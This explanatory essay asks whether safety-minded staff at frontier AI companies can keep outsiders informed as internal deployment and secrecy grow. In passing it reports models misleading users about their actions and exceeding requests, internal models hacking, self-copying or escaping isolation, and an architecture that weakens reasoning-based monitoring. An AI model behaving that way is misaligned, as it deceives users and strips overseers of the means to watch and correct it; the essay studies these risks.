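# Whether safety-minded staff inside AI companies keep outsiders informed as secrecy grows

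## What is the case for keeping safety-minded people inside AI companies?

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Many writers call them "labs". Some people work for these companies despite thinking that such models could cause a catastrophe, and people who worry about AI have long disagreed about whether they should. The debate picked up again in autumn 2026. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged worried staff to leave. The following month, the Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* described the choice as quitting in protest or staying to fight.

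The visibility argument for keeping safety-minded people inside AI companies is that outsiders can learn from them what happens there. Safety-minded people here means employees who take catastrophic risk from AI seriously, whatever their job, and outsiders are researchers, advocates, journalists and officials who do not work at the companies. The companies publish only part of what they do, and if they publish less and less, their own staff may become the only people who can see what they are building and warn others. Most of the reasons people give for staying are instead about what an employee can get done at the company.

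### What safety staff do

Some safety-minded insiders work on safety full-time. Bilal Chughtai's *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, written shortly before he started such a job, gives a fair idea of the work. Staff test whether a new model could do particular dangerous things and whether the safeguards against them work. They deliberately build models that show a dangerous behaviour to test safety methods on. They also look for ways to supervise systems more capable than the supervisors, and study what goes on inside a model's neural network.

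In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni describe their work at OpenAI, which dismissed them in October 2026 for reasons that the two sides dispute. Korbak studied whether a monitor can catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out, and why this had become harder with OpenAI's newer models. Wang co-led the programme for safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Balesni tested models for signs that they pursue aims their makers did not intend.

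Few people at AI companies work on safety. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's column, puts the count at roughly 373 out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The count depends on which jobs are considered safety work, and it leaves out many safety-minded insiders. For example, an engineer who keeps the training runs going and worries about where they lead may well see more than the safety team does.

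### Why a model can matter before its release

This matters because companies use their models internally first, so a model can become important before the public gets it. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, including AI research, before or without public release.

Suppose a company finishes training a model and its researchers start using it for their own work. Within weeks, they are getting through experiments several times faster than before. The company then delays the release, perhaps because the safety tests went badly or because it wants to keep the advantage to itself for a while. Does anyone outside the company have reason to care about a model that no customer has used?

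*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes three such dangers. A thief could steal the model. Someone at the company could misuse it. The model itself, working as an agent with little supervision, could pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control. All three dangers begin well before release, so a test just before release comes too late. Something similar to the third happened in 2026, when unreleased models were behind the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

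The version that staff use may also be riskier. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, including those the public version would refuse. An internal model may also read the company's private code, write to parts of it and launch training runs. Because it helps build its successors, what happens with it affects later public models.

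Outsiders can learn about a released model in many ways, as Kwon and Casper point out. Users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. A model kept inside the company produces none of this evidence, so the public learns only what the company chooses to disclose. In the imagined case, outsiders would see only that the company hadn't released a new product for a while.

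In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect such a delay to become permanent for some systems, as companies keep a growing number of them in-house. Their reasoning is mostly economic. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour in an AI company, so a model that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than on the market, and the leading company can use it to get further ahead. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and these were guesses. One participant described how a company could train a very strong model, never release it, and use it to train the cheaper models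 that customers get.

The imagined case is now close to real. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model was widely used internally during the later stages of its development, and that staff had an average fourfold productivity gain from it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents across its whole research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, up from less than one before June. OpenAI warns that research has other bottlenecks and that overall progress probably does not keep pace with these numbers, which seems right.

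In both of those examples, the company itself told the public. In November 2026, by contrast, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of the internal debates. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that people there were arguing over whether to keep future models for internal use only. The visibility argument is about roughly this kind of news.

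### The argument, in a strong and a weak version

The strongest version of the argument is that the public, and even AI safety researchers elsewhere, will find it harder to know when AI has reached a dangerous point, because research is growing more secretive as the stakes rise and companies are using more models that they do not share. Someone inside would know, so it is worth having people there who understand the danger and would warn others when it matters.

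In *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked*, a discussion thread on whether AI companies should have safety staff at all, one participant argued that employees, unlike outsiders, can blow the whistle on flagrantly reckless behaviour, and that even an employee who failed to prevent a disaster could leave a paper trail of internal concerns. Another participant called this the crux and said the hope depended on some employees having the nerve to do it. In their letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni assert the factual premise of this argument, that safety staff "see risks before anyone else".

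The strong version is whistleblowing, which means reporting suspected danger or wrongdoing to a regulator, a board or the public, against the employer's wishes or outside its normal channels. Most people would do that once in a career, if ever. A whistleblower might, for example, give an official or a newspaper evidence that the company is secretly automating its research. In the weaker version, an employee follows progress inside the company and lets allies outside know about important developments. That employee might tell a friend at a safety organization that it could be wise to plan for faster progress than one would expect from the public models.

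The two versions have different requirements. An employee who raises an alarm has to convince strangers, so they need strong evidence of a clear danger. Private conversations between people who trust each other require much less proof, but the employee has to be able to have them repeatedly without breaking a confidentiality agreement, which rules out much of what would be worth saying.

### Two other reasons for taking the job

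People often conflate the visibility argument with two others. One is that a worried employee might change the company's decisions. The other is that employees have access to the newest models and plenty of computing power, which help with a lot of safety research.

Chughtai's post gives seven reasons for joining a safety team, including access to models and computing power, a shorter route from research to the systems that matter, good colleagues and career prospects. None of them is about keeping outsiders informed. The nearest is being "close to the action", but the benefit there is that employees come to understand how AI development works, which helps them decide what to work on later. They could keep that knowledge to themselves for years. The reasons against joining include possible limits on speaking publicly, especially about safety and how soon powerful AI will arrive, and on working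 with people outside the company.

Chughtai is fairly pessimistic about how much influence safety-minded staff have. Many safety-focused employees, some very senior, left OpenAI in spring 2024 after losing confidence that its leadership would give safety enough weight. But employees do have some power, since staff support is why Sam Altman was still running the company after the 2023 board crisis.

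In the imagined case, each of the three reasons can apply without the others. One employee might use their influence to persuade the managers to test the new model properly before the whole company starts using it, but outsiders would learn nothing from this. Another might use the model to work out a better safety method and publish the method without mentioning the model. A third, whom no manager listens to, could still write to a regulator, so the visibility argument can hold for someone with no influence. A person could also have excellent reasons to take the job even if the visibility argument were worthless.

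But staff can use their influence to make companies more open with outsiders. Astral Codex Ten suggests that organized staff could demand that their companies disclose how they divide up computing power, or publish what outsiders need to measure how fast AI is speeding up AI research. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin wants staff to object loudly inside their companies, and sometimes to quit and speak in public. Wiblin thinks this works partly because companies fear losing the people they need.

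### Five premises

For the visibility argument to go through, all of the following have to be true:

1. The company is hiding something important from outsiders.
2. A safety-minded employee sees it.
3. That employee can pass it on.
4. Outsiders believe it and can act on it.
5. One more such employee changes the odds.

The argument fails if any one of these five premises is false, so even modest doubts about each add up. As an illustration, if each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be only about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

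Greater secrecy makes it more likely that an AI company is hiding something important, but it also tends to reduce the number of employees who know about it and make the consequences of telling outsiders more severe. Growing secrecy therefore doesn't necessarily make insiders more useful to the rest of the world, and it might make them less useful.

The company with the fast new model could be hiding quite specific information. Charnock and colleagues list what they think outsiders should know about internal models, including how far ahead of the public models they are, how long they run without a human steering them, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They note that there is no standard procedure for reporting this information.

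If a company put off launching a new model, the people who trained and tested it would know, as would the executives who made the decision. A researcher who used the model every day would know that it was very good, but might have no idea how much faster the company as a whole was moving, since measuring that takes figures from many teams. Someone in sales might know only that a date had slipped. Companies can also compartmentalize information, which means restricting it to the people who need it for their work. Critics of the argument expect that a new hire would not be given access.

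Safety-minded employees could tell a manager or the board what they know, but outsiders learn nothing from that unless the information goes further. They could also tell regulators, journalists, independent assessors or friends, though they may not be free to talk to all of them. Chughtai found that the limits on public speech differ wildly from company to company. METR called for much stronger whistleblower protections, so that the public could have some assurance that companies follow their own safety policies.

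Companies already call their products astonishing, so an outsider who heard the same from an insider would want firmer evidence, such as internal measurements or a document. Delaying a release could also mislead people, because holding a model back looks like caution and might reasonably reassure an official. Yet, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The insider would have to explain to someone able to act that the risky part is already under way.

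The value of one additional hire depends on who already works at the company and who would otherwise get the job. The companies already have many worried staff. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Chughtai notes that far more people want safety jobs there than the companies can hire, so anyone who turns one down may be replaced by somebody with much the same worries and the same view of the imagined model.

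## How much do employees know that outsiders do not, and is the gap growing?

Buck Shlegeris is an outsider who runs Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), he compared the private information that normally comes with a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic with early access to what he would otherwise learn later. He estimated in May 2026 that having the inside information would be as useful for making AI go well as knowing everything he would otherwise know about 2.5 months later. He wasn't very sure of this estimate, but the median answer from AI company staff he had asked was similar.

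This estimate is for someone like Shlegeris, who hears the industry's rumours and talks to researchers at AI companies all the time. The researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of. Other researchers occasionally tell him things that sound like valuable secrets. A journalist or a senator's adviser hears much less, and would need to see further into the future to match what an employee knows.

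The estimate also depends partly on insiders doing what the visibility argument recommends. Shlegeris is only 2.5 months behind because people inside the companies want him to be well informed, and he would fall further behind if they all left or stopped talking to him.

Taking a job at an AI company closes only part of the gap. Employees learn their own company's secrets but wait for news of the others like everyone else, although some companies are fairly good at tracking rumours about competitors. Companies also keep some information from their own staff. Shlegeris guesses that taking a technical job closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher like him and the chief executive.

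### What the extra knowledge consists of

Shlegeris thinks the most valuable private knowledge is about safety practice: how a company trains its models to behave, what tends to go wrong, and what staff do about it. His main example is character training, in which a company shapes a model's personality and values. Outsiders know very little about how the leading companies do this, or how they combine it with training that makes a model more capable. Those details could matter a lot to anyone trying to work out whether a model might be scheming, that is, pretending to share its makers' aims while pursuing others.

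Employees also get to know the people in charge. Someone who has watched managers react to a worrying test result has some idea of how they would behave in a crisis. This is hard for outsiders to learn, even though nobody is keeping it secret.

It is less clear how much this private information changes anyone's mind. Some employees Shlegeris knows revised their views on the risk moderately after seeing how their company trains its models, while others said the information made no great difference. One commenter on the post thought character training was already fairly open, since both OpenAI and Anthropic write about it. Another wondered why companies would keep it secret at all, given that it is worth less to competitors than a technique for making models smarter.

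Shlegeris ranks knowledge of what new models can do second, though most people would probably think of it first. Staff can use a model before it is announced, but by spring 2026 companies were releasing most models soon after training and testing them, so the head start was short. Staff also sometimes misjudge models. ChatGPT's success surprised the people who had worked on it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was much better than most people at American AI companies seem to have expected.

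Shlegeris puts algorithms and architecture (the methods and designs behind the models) last. He doubts that the companies have many big secrets here, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, are not that far behind the best closed ones despite less computing power and worse data. He also doubts that such secrets matter much for safety. He thinks none of the architecture changes that have become public since OpenAI's first GPT model are important for understanding whether AI will do what people want.

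He allows some exceptions. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, and outsiders could have used them to predict progress. OpenAI staff probably also knew long before anyone else that rewarding agents for completing long tasks would not by itself produce massive gains. OpenAI was also secretive at first about training models to reason in writing before they answer, a technique that has been very important for both capabilities and safety.

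Several commenters doubted that open models are good evidence that the companies are hiding little. One had the impression that the companies had kept many trade secrets from the public, and that these leaked between companies much more than to open-model developers. Distillation could explain why open models still perform similarly, since their developers train them on the answers of closed models and can get similar results without knowing the methods. Shlegeris concedes in a footnote that the gap in algorithms is therefore larger than the gap in performance. Another commenter argued that even the performance gap is larger than it looks, because open-model developers concentrate on coding and agent tasks and are less careful to keep test questions out of their training data.

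The same discussion raised a problem with measuring the gap in months at all. People inside a company may think about an idea and work on it for years before the company knows whether it will succeed. Many of the ideas fail, but the commenter who made this point still found them a far better guide to the future than what people post on Twitter. Somebody else pointed out that researchers learn more from running their own experiments than from reading about other people's, so an outsider who could read every internal document would still understand less than the staff. (Working inside can also make people understand less. Employees who are sure that their company has already found the secret to something may ignore outside research on it.)

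For whistleblowing, the average gap between what employees and outsiders know matters less than the largest single gap. An employee could be two months ahead of outsiders on nearly everything and still know one thing that outsiders would take a year to discover.

### A secret of the least important kind

Less than four months after Shlegeris published his ranking, a secret about architecture turned out to matter a lot. On September 1, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* revealed that OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, used a new technique that improved its performance but made it show less of the written reasoning that monitors check for misbehaviour. Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026) explains that the technique, known as recurrent depth or opaque recurrence, runs the same query through an internal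 loop several times, which leaves fewer readable traces.

Shlegeris, one of the best-connected outsiders in the field, was reacting to a news story when he wrote that he was extremely worried. According to Infobae, he thought OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence and destroy this kind of monitoring, but he did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. That was the most important fact, and people at OpenAI were in a position to measure it.

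OpenAI disputed the story. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", and *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports him saying that OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' written reasoning interpretable. But Mint's *Caution* notes that when OpenAI launched Astra soon afterwards, it acknowledged that its ability to monitor the model had "decreased" compared with the previous one.

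A Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes AI company staff discussing efforts to build more opaque models over the summer. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, had drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such models. People close to the industry therefore had the general worry a few months before the public did, which roughly fits Shlegeris's figure of 2.5 months. But his ranking looks wrong, because he had not expected architecture to be a big source of inside information that matters for safety.

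### How long companies have kept models to themselves

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* notes that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further improvements before the release. Much of the delay was caution of the kind worried outsiders ask for, but those outsiders could have used the months too. Shlegeris would have liked to know at the time how much more intelligent the model was than people expected.

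Outsiders waited longer for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The project had existed under the name Q* since at least November 2023, ten months before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024.

In 2026, outsiders heard about Anthropic's Claude Mythos much sooner, but the public still could not use it four months after its first internal deployment. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* dates that deployment to February 24. On April 7, Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a document on what a model can do and what risks it poses. The delay was six weeks, or a month by Shlegeris's rougher estimate. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that publishing the card was unusual for a model the company did not intend to release publicly.

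OpenAI's cases from the same year are a mixture:

- In March, Sam Altman told employees in a memo that the company had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud and would have something "very strong" in a few weeks. The Information soon had the memo, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. Outsiders thus knew of the model before it was ready, but they had only the chief executive's praise to go on.
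- In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused staff access to an unreleased model because of unexpected behaviour. The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* identifies it as the one behind a recent result in mathematics, the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Outsiders had seen a product of the model without being able to examine the model.
- On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* told the public that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This was before the release, and on the same day as the news of its hidden technique.
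- On September 28, OpenAI said that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In testing, the model had been too willing to mislead users about its actions and to go beyond what they had asked for, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026).

Outsiders now seem to hear what a new model can do within weeks, rather than most of a year as in 2023 and 2024, but they may not be able to check it any sooner.

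The record is also flawed because it includes only models that the public eventually heard about. A model that a company had kept completely secret for a year would not appear in it. Many of the security incidents that became public in 2026 involved internal models that OpenAI had never scheduled for release, so they have no release date to count back from. Altman admitted that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents. The employees who told Mills in November about unreleased models far stronger than anything on sale may have been describing other models that were never scheduled for release.

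### Are the companies becoming more secretive?

The best-known measurement suggests that AI companies are disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 37 of 2023. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. This was still the latest edition when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) covered it in October 2026.

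Little of this drop should count as evidence of secrecy. The researchers changed the questions in 2025, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also notes, and added companies such as xAI, whose score of 14 lowered the average. In 2024, every company in the index wrote its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information on Anthropic and five others themselves. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so this change could easily explain Anthropic's 5-point drop. A few companies clearly did become less transparent. AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but did not in 2025.

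Most of what the index measures also has little bearing on the visibility argument. It covers topics such as training data, energy use and usage policies for a company's flagship model. A company could score well on all of them without disclosing a stronger model that only its staff use.

Limits on publishing research are more relevant. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post, cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that new rules at Google DeepMind required researchers to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former staff told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.

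Current and former OpenAI employees give different accounts of how freely the company publishes safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work goes unpublished. Steven Adler, another former employee, reported resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, thought the company published most of its research on such risks, though he said he was perhaps unusually good at ignoring pressure. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports a former OpenAI policy researcher's view that approval had become harder to get over the years, particularly for work that raised a problem without offering a solution. Anthropic researchers said they were generally very free to publish, and that the main drawback was the time it took.

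The post suggests that companies sometimes hoard safety research for commercial reasons, but says that most unpublished research probably has duller explanations, such as a lack of time to write it up. That seems largely right, but outsiders can't read the research in either case. They miss knowledge about safety practice, which Shlegeris considers the most valuable kind.

OpenAI has also become stricter about leaks. After the Astra story, it opened an investigation, and its security team asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones. According to the Hindustan Times, investigators found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with an outside safety researcher, whom Balesni identifies as Greenblatt. OpenAI fired all three a week later. The company said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns,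 according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The three deny sharing anything confidential, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak.

Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Shlegeris, who was a colleague of Greenblatt's at Redwood, made his estimate months before the dismissals. If staff now talk less often to outsiders like these two, the estimate of 2.5 months is probably too low.

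In October, by contrast, Anthropic invited in a group of outside assessors and told its staff to share information with them. However, it excluded model architectures because it thought they were too likely to leak, and that omission is uncomfortable after Astra.

There is also evidence against growing secrecy. Anthropic voluntarily described Mythos at length, and OpenAI told the public about Astra's hacking abilities before launch and explained why it shelved its successor. New laws also require the largest developers to disclose some of this information. Critics remain largely unimpressed. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, graded nine AI companies in six areas, including information sharing. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, no company got an A in any of them.

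Overall, the companies seem to be saying more about what their models can do and less about how they make them. Wan and colleagues found a similar split in 2025. Most companies disclosed the results of tests for abilities and risks, but gave too little detail on methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. They were most secretive about training data and computing power. Even a long system card covers only what the company chose to test and include, while an employee can know what it left out.

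### Why the gap may shrink and then widen

In May, Shlegeris expected employees to lose some of their knowledge advantage over outsiders in the near term. OpenAI had a comfortable lead when it held GPT-4 back for seven months, but by 2026 its competitors were so close that it probably could not hold back its best model for that long. When a company releases a model earlier, its employees have less of a head start in learning about it.

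He expected this to reverse if one company's AI began to speed up the company's own research enough to put it solidly ahead. Such a company would have less reason to release its best model, as Stix and colleagues also expect, and there might also be much less gossip. Companies also have a commercial reason to sell finished products, such as coding agents and research assistants, instead of plain access to a model. The margins are higher, and customers see less of what the underlying model is doing.

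It's hard to tell which of these phases the industry was in by the end of 2026. OpenAI's AI agents were doing about three workdays of research for every workday done by a human, and staff at both leading companies were arguing over whether to keep future models internal. But OpenAI launched Astra within weeks of finding that it was dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and it probably would have waited if it had been in a position to.

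Delaying releases out of caution can also widen the gap, as AI Futures Project argues in a post on the subject. When a company tests a finished model for months before selling it, or the government holds up the sale, staff can usually keep using the model to build the next one. In June 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners for two and a half weeks, and restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The post recommends against delaying a public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. The author holds this view tentatively, and accepts that an early release also helps competitors with their own AI research. But if this view is right, some of the safety measures that worried outsiders have campaigned for are making those outsiders more dependent on insiders.

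A lead of 2.5 months also covers more progress when progress is faster. *Over eight months of progress in two* looks at Anthropic's measurements on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rose by about 8 points between Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and Mythos Preview in early April, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months. At three times the old speed, someone 2.5 months behind is missing as much progress as someone 7.5 months behind used to. This is a single jump between two models, so the speed may not last. If it did, outside researchers could find that much of their work was irrelevant by the time they finished it, and the public might be consulted after the important decisions had become irreversible.

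### Could a company build AGI in secret?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts AI progress, guessed in 2025 that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when it is announced. He expected leaders to wait longer to announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), while they used it to build even stronger systems. By AGI, he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* gives his account of how this secrecy could happen.

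AI companies might hide what their latest systems can do because they fear a public backlash, or worry that competitors would race harder or that the government would shut them down. Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid the atomic bomb from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. Secrecy would also be easier than in the past, because a company with AGI would need fewer people. Only the leadership, security staff and a few teams would know what the latest systems could do.

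Kokotajlo worries most about how few people would be checking the system. Perhaps a few dozen would be responsible for finding out whether it could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. He thinks such a group would most likely end up with AI that is not on humanity's side while believing that it is. Even if the AI did what they wanted, they would have enormous power over everyone else.

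Kokotajlo used to think openness would make things worse by speeding up the AI race. He changed his mind because he came to believe that competitors would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would find out regardless, just as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while it was still secret from Congress. He therefore wants companies to publish what their internal models can do, give thousands of outside researchers monitored access to them, and let employees publicly criticize the company's safety arguments without asking permission.

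One partly convincing reply is that people in the industry and investors would basically know what was going on. Reporters got hold of Altman's memo about Spud before the model was finished. Researchers interviewed about automating AI research also said news of new capabilities would spread because insiders leak milestones, companies tend to boast, and they are under pressure to make money. A company that needs billions of dollars has to tell its investors something, and it cannot hide its data centres.

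But the reply is weaker than it seems, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is serving customers or running thousands of AI researchers, and a company could pay for much of the work by selling weaker models. More importantly, a rumour among investors is of little use to an official who has to justify acting on it. As the reply itself notes, people can dismiss the whole thing as hype if there is no credible source. An insider with evidence is therefore still valuable even if everyone in the industry half knows, though more for confirming what people suspect than for telling them something new.

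Another objection is that openness would help competitors, since a company's internal results would show them which research directions work. Kokotajlo accepts this drawback but thinks people exaggerate it. Its size depends largely on how far behind the competitors are and how much they would learn, and nobody has good numbers for either.

### What an ordinary employee does not see

Many employees may not know what their company is doing, although all of this assumes that they do. Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) imagines a careless AI company where only ten staff are really concerned about AI escaping human control, and asks what they could achieve. One commenter replied that the company might stop its departments from sharing information, and had heard that this was already happening to some extent. The ten would then have to rely on people in other teams to tell them about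 anything risky.

Even without a policy of secrecy, an employee may know nothing about the company's most dangerous project simply because they weren't in the right meeting. Another commenter, drawing on experience at Google, argued that information flows poorly by default in any fast-moving organization with more than a thousand people, and that companies have to work to prevent this.

The first commenter also described a "company-inside-the-company". If AI does most of the work, a small trusted group could run a secret project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, while everyone else carried on with ordinary business. The leaders might do this because they feared leaks, which would be understandable, or because they wanted to seize power.

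A secret project on this scale used to need a lot of people, and some of them would talk. Suppose 300 people know about a project, and each has a 1% chance of telling an outsider before it is finished. If they act independently, the chance that at least one talks is about 95%. With 30 people, it falls to about 26%. The true figure would probably be lower, because the leaders would pick the 30 partly for their discretion and would be unlikely to pick people known for worrying about AI.

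AI agents could do the work of the other 270. A company can read everything an agent writes, erase its memory and cut it off from the outside world, none of which it can do to a human researcher. In 2026, however, several agents escaped that isolation.

The rest of the staff would still notice some signs of a large secret project, because it would take scarce computing power from other teams. When OpenAI wanted more computing power for Spud and other priorities, it decided to shut down its video app, Sora. Someone on the Sora team could have inferred that the company had something more important to run, but not what it was or whether it was safe.

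## How can what an employee knows reach people outside?

Suppose a researcher at the imagined company has seen how much its fast new model speeds up research and knows that the model's safety tests went badly. They could talk to a friend, put the results in a paper, voice their worries publicly, resign and explain why, report the company to a regulator, or go to a journalist. With the later options, the researcher generally risks more and can reveal more specific information. Resigning is an exception, because the researcher gives up their job but conveys mostly an opinion.

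### Speaking with the employer's consent

The easiest way is conversation. A researcher can hint to a friend that they have become more worried without breaking a confidentiality agreement. A friend who has known the researcher for years can learn quite a lot from this, because they know how easily the researcher gets alarmed. The hint is of little use to anyone else. For example, an official who hears third-hand that an unnamed person at an AI company is worried has little reason to act.

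These conversations also depend on what the employer tolerates, which can change quickly. After the dismissals at OpenAI, employees who can't tell what they're allowed to discuss will probably say much less than their employer would tolerate.

Papers and risk reports are much better for sharing evidence. In a risk report, a company describes the dangers it sees in its models and its evidence about them. The researcher might help write one and argue for including the failed tests, though this would take some time and perhaps irritate some colleagues. Outsiders can then study the numbers, compare them with the next report and show them to officials. But the company decides what to include and when to publish. It might not disclose the failed tests until it releases the model, after using it for months to build the next one.

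Staff have some recourse if their company's report is false. California prohibits the largest AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of the state's AI safety law, notes that the law protects employees who report such statements to the authorities. A company report that merely leaves something out is harder to challenge, particularly because the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

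Employees can also speak publicly under their own names, though usually about AI in general rather than unreleased models. Large companies tend to require permission for interviews and podcasts, and their press offices may want to edit the result. Someone who embarrasses the company is more likely to lose that permission than their job, at least the first time.

Outsiders should therefore assume that an employee speaking to a large audience is leaving things out. This can do some harm, because people who hear a cheerful technical interview with a safety researcher may conclude that the experts have everything under control, when the researcher thinks the whole AI race is reckless. Some outsiders want staff to voice such concerns every time they speak. One reply is that bad publicity would make executives see safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening to them.

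Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, raised a related objection in 2024, when current and former staff of AI companies demanded a right to warn the public. According to TIME, he argued that safety work depends on trust, so colleagues need to know that safety staff will keep their confidences. He is right that people will be less candid with a colleague who might go public. But keeping concerns inside the company helps only if its leaders act on them.

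### Resigning, reporting and leaking

A public resignation gets attention partly because the person gives up a salary, access to the models and often the chance to earn more shares, which gives outsiders some reason to think they mean what they say. In September 2026, a researcher left Anthropic and wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes lawmakers under pressure to respond, although President Trump called the danger a hoax. The resignation doesn't fully explain that pressure. The leaders of four AI companies endorsed a slowdown at around the same time, and members of Congress had already introduced two of the bills that WLRN lists in July.

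Confidentiality duties usually continue after an employee leaves. The researcher in the imagined case could resign and say that they no longer trust the company, but not that the model failed its safety tests. They would also lose access to new inside information once they left.

Reporting to a regulator is the main way to pass on confidential details with legal protection. The official can keep the report secret while checking it, so the employee doesn't have to convince the public. But the public may never hear about it, and the official may be unable to act. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal agency has established authority over catastrophic AI risks. The company might also move the employee to a job without access to sensitive information, which is probably harder to challenge in court than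 a dismissal.

Journalists can take almost anything, including documents, and check it with other people, which makes a leak more credible than the word of one anonymous person. Few of the people behind Mills's report on unreleased models, for example, needed to know the whole story. An anonymous Google DeepMind employee told The Washington Post that the public often has no other way to learn about harms from AI, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

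Leakers face no penalty unless they are identified, but then they can lose their jobs and be sued. Whistleblower law usually doesn't help them, because it mostly protects reports to authorities. Leaks also make things harder for other employees. Outsiders learned something important from the Astra story, but the investigation that followed probably made people more reluctant to have ordinary conversations.

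### Contracts, shares and social pressure

A confidentiality agreement bars an employee from sharing company information, while a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticizing the company, even if everything they say is already public. Someone who has signed only a confidentiality agreement can call the company reckless but may not be able to share the information behind that judgment.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement and told them they could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they refused. Kokotajlo refused when he left in April 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. After the news site Vox reported on the practice, OpenAI said it would not take back equity from former employees who criticized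 it.

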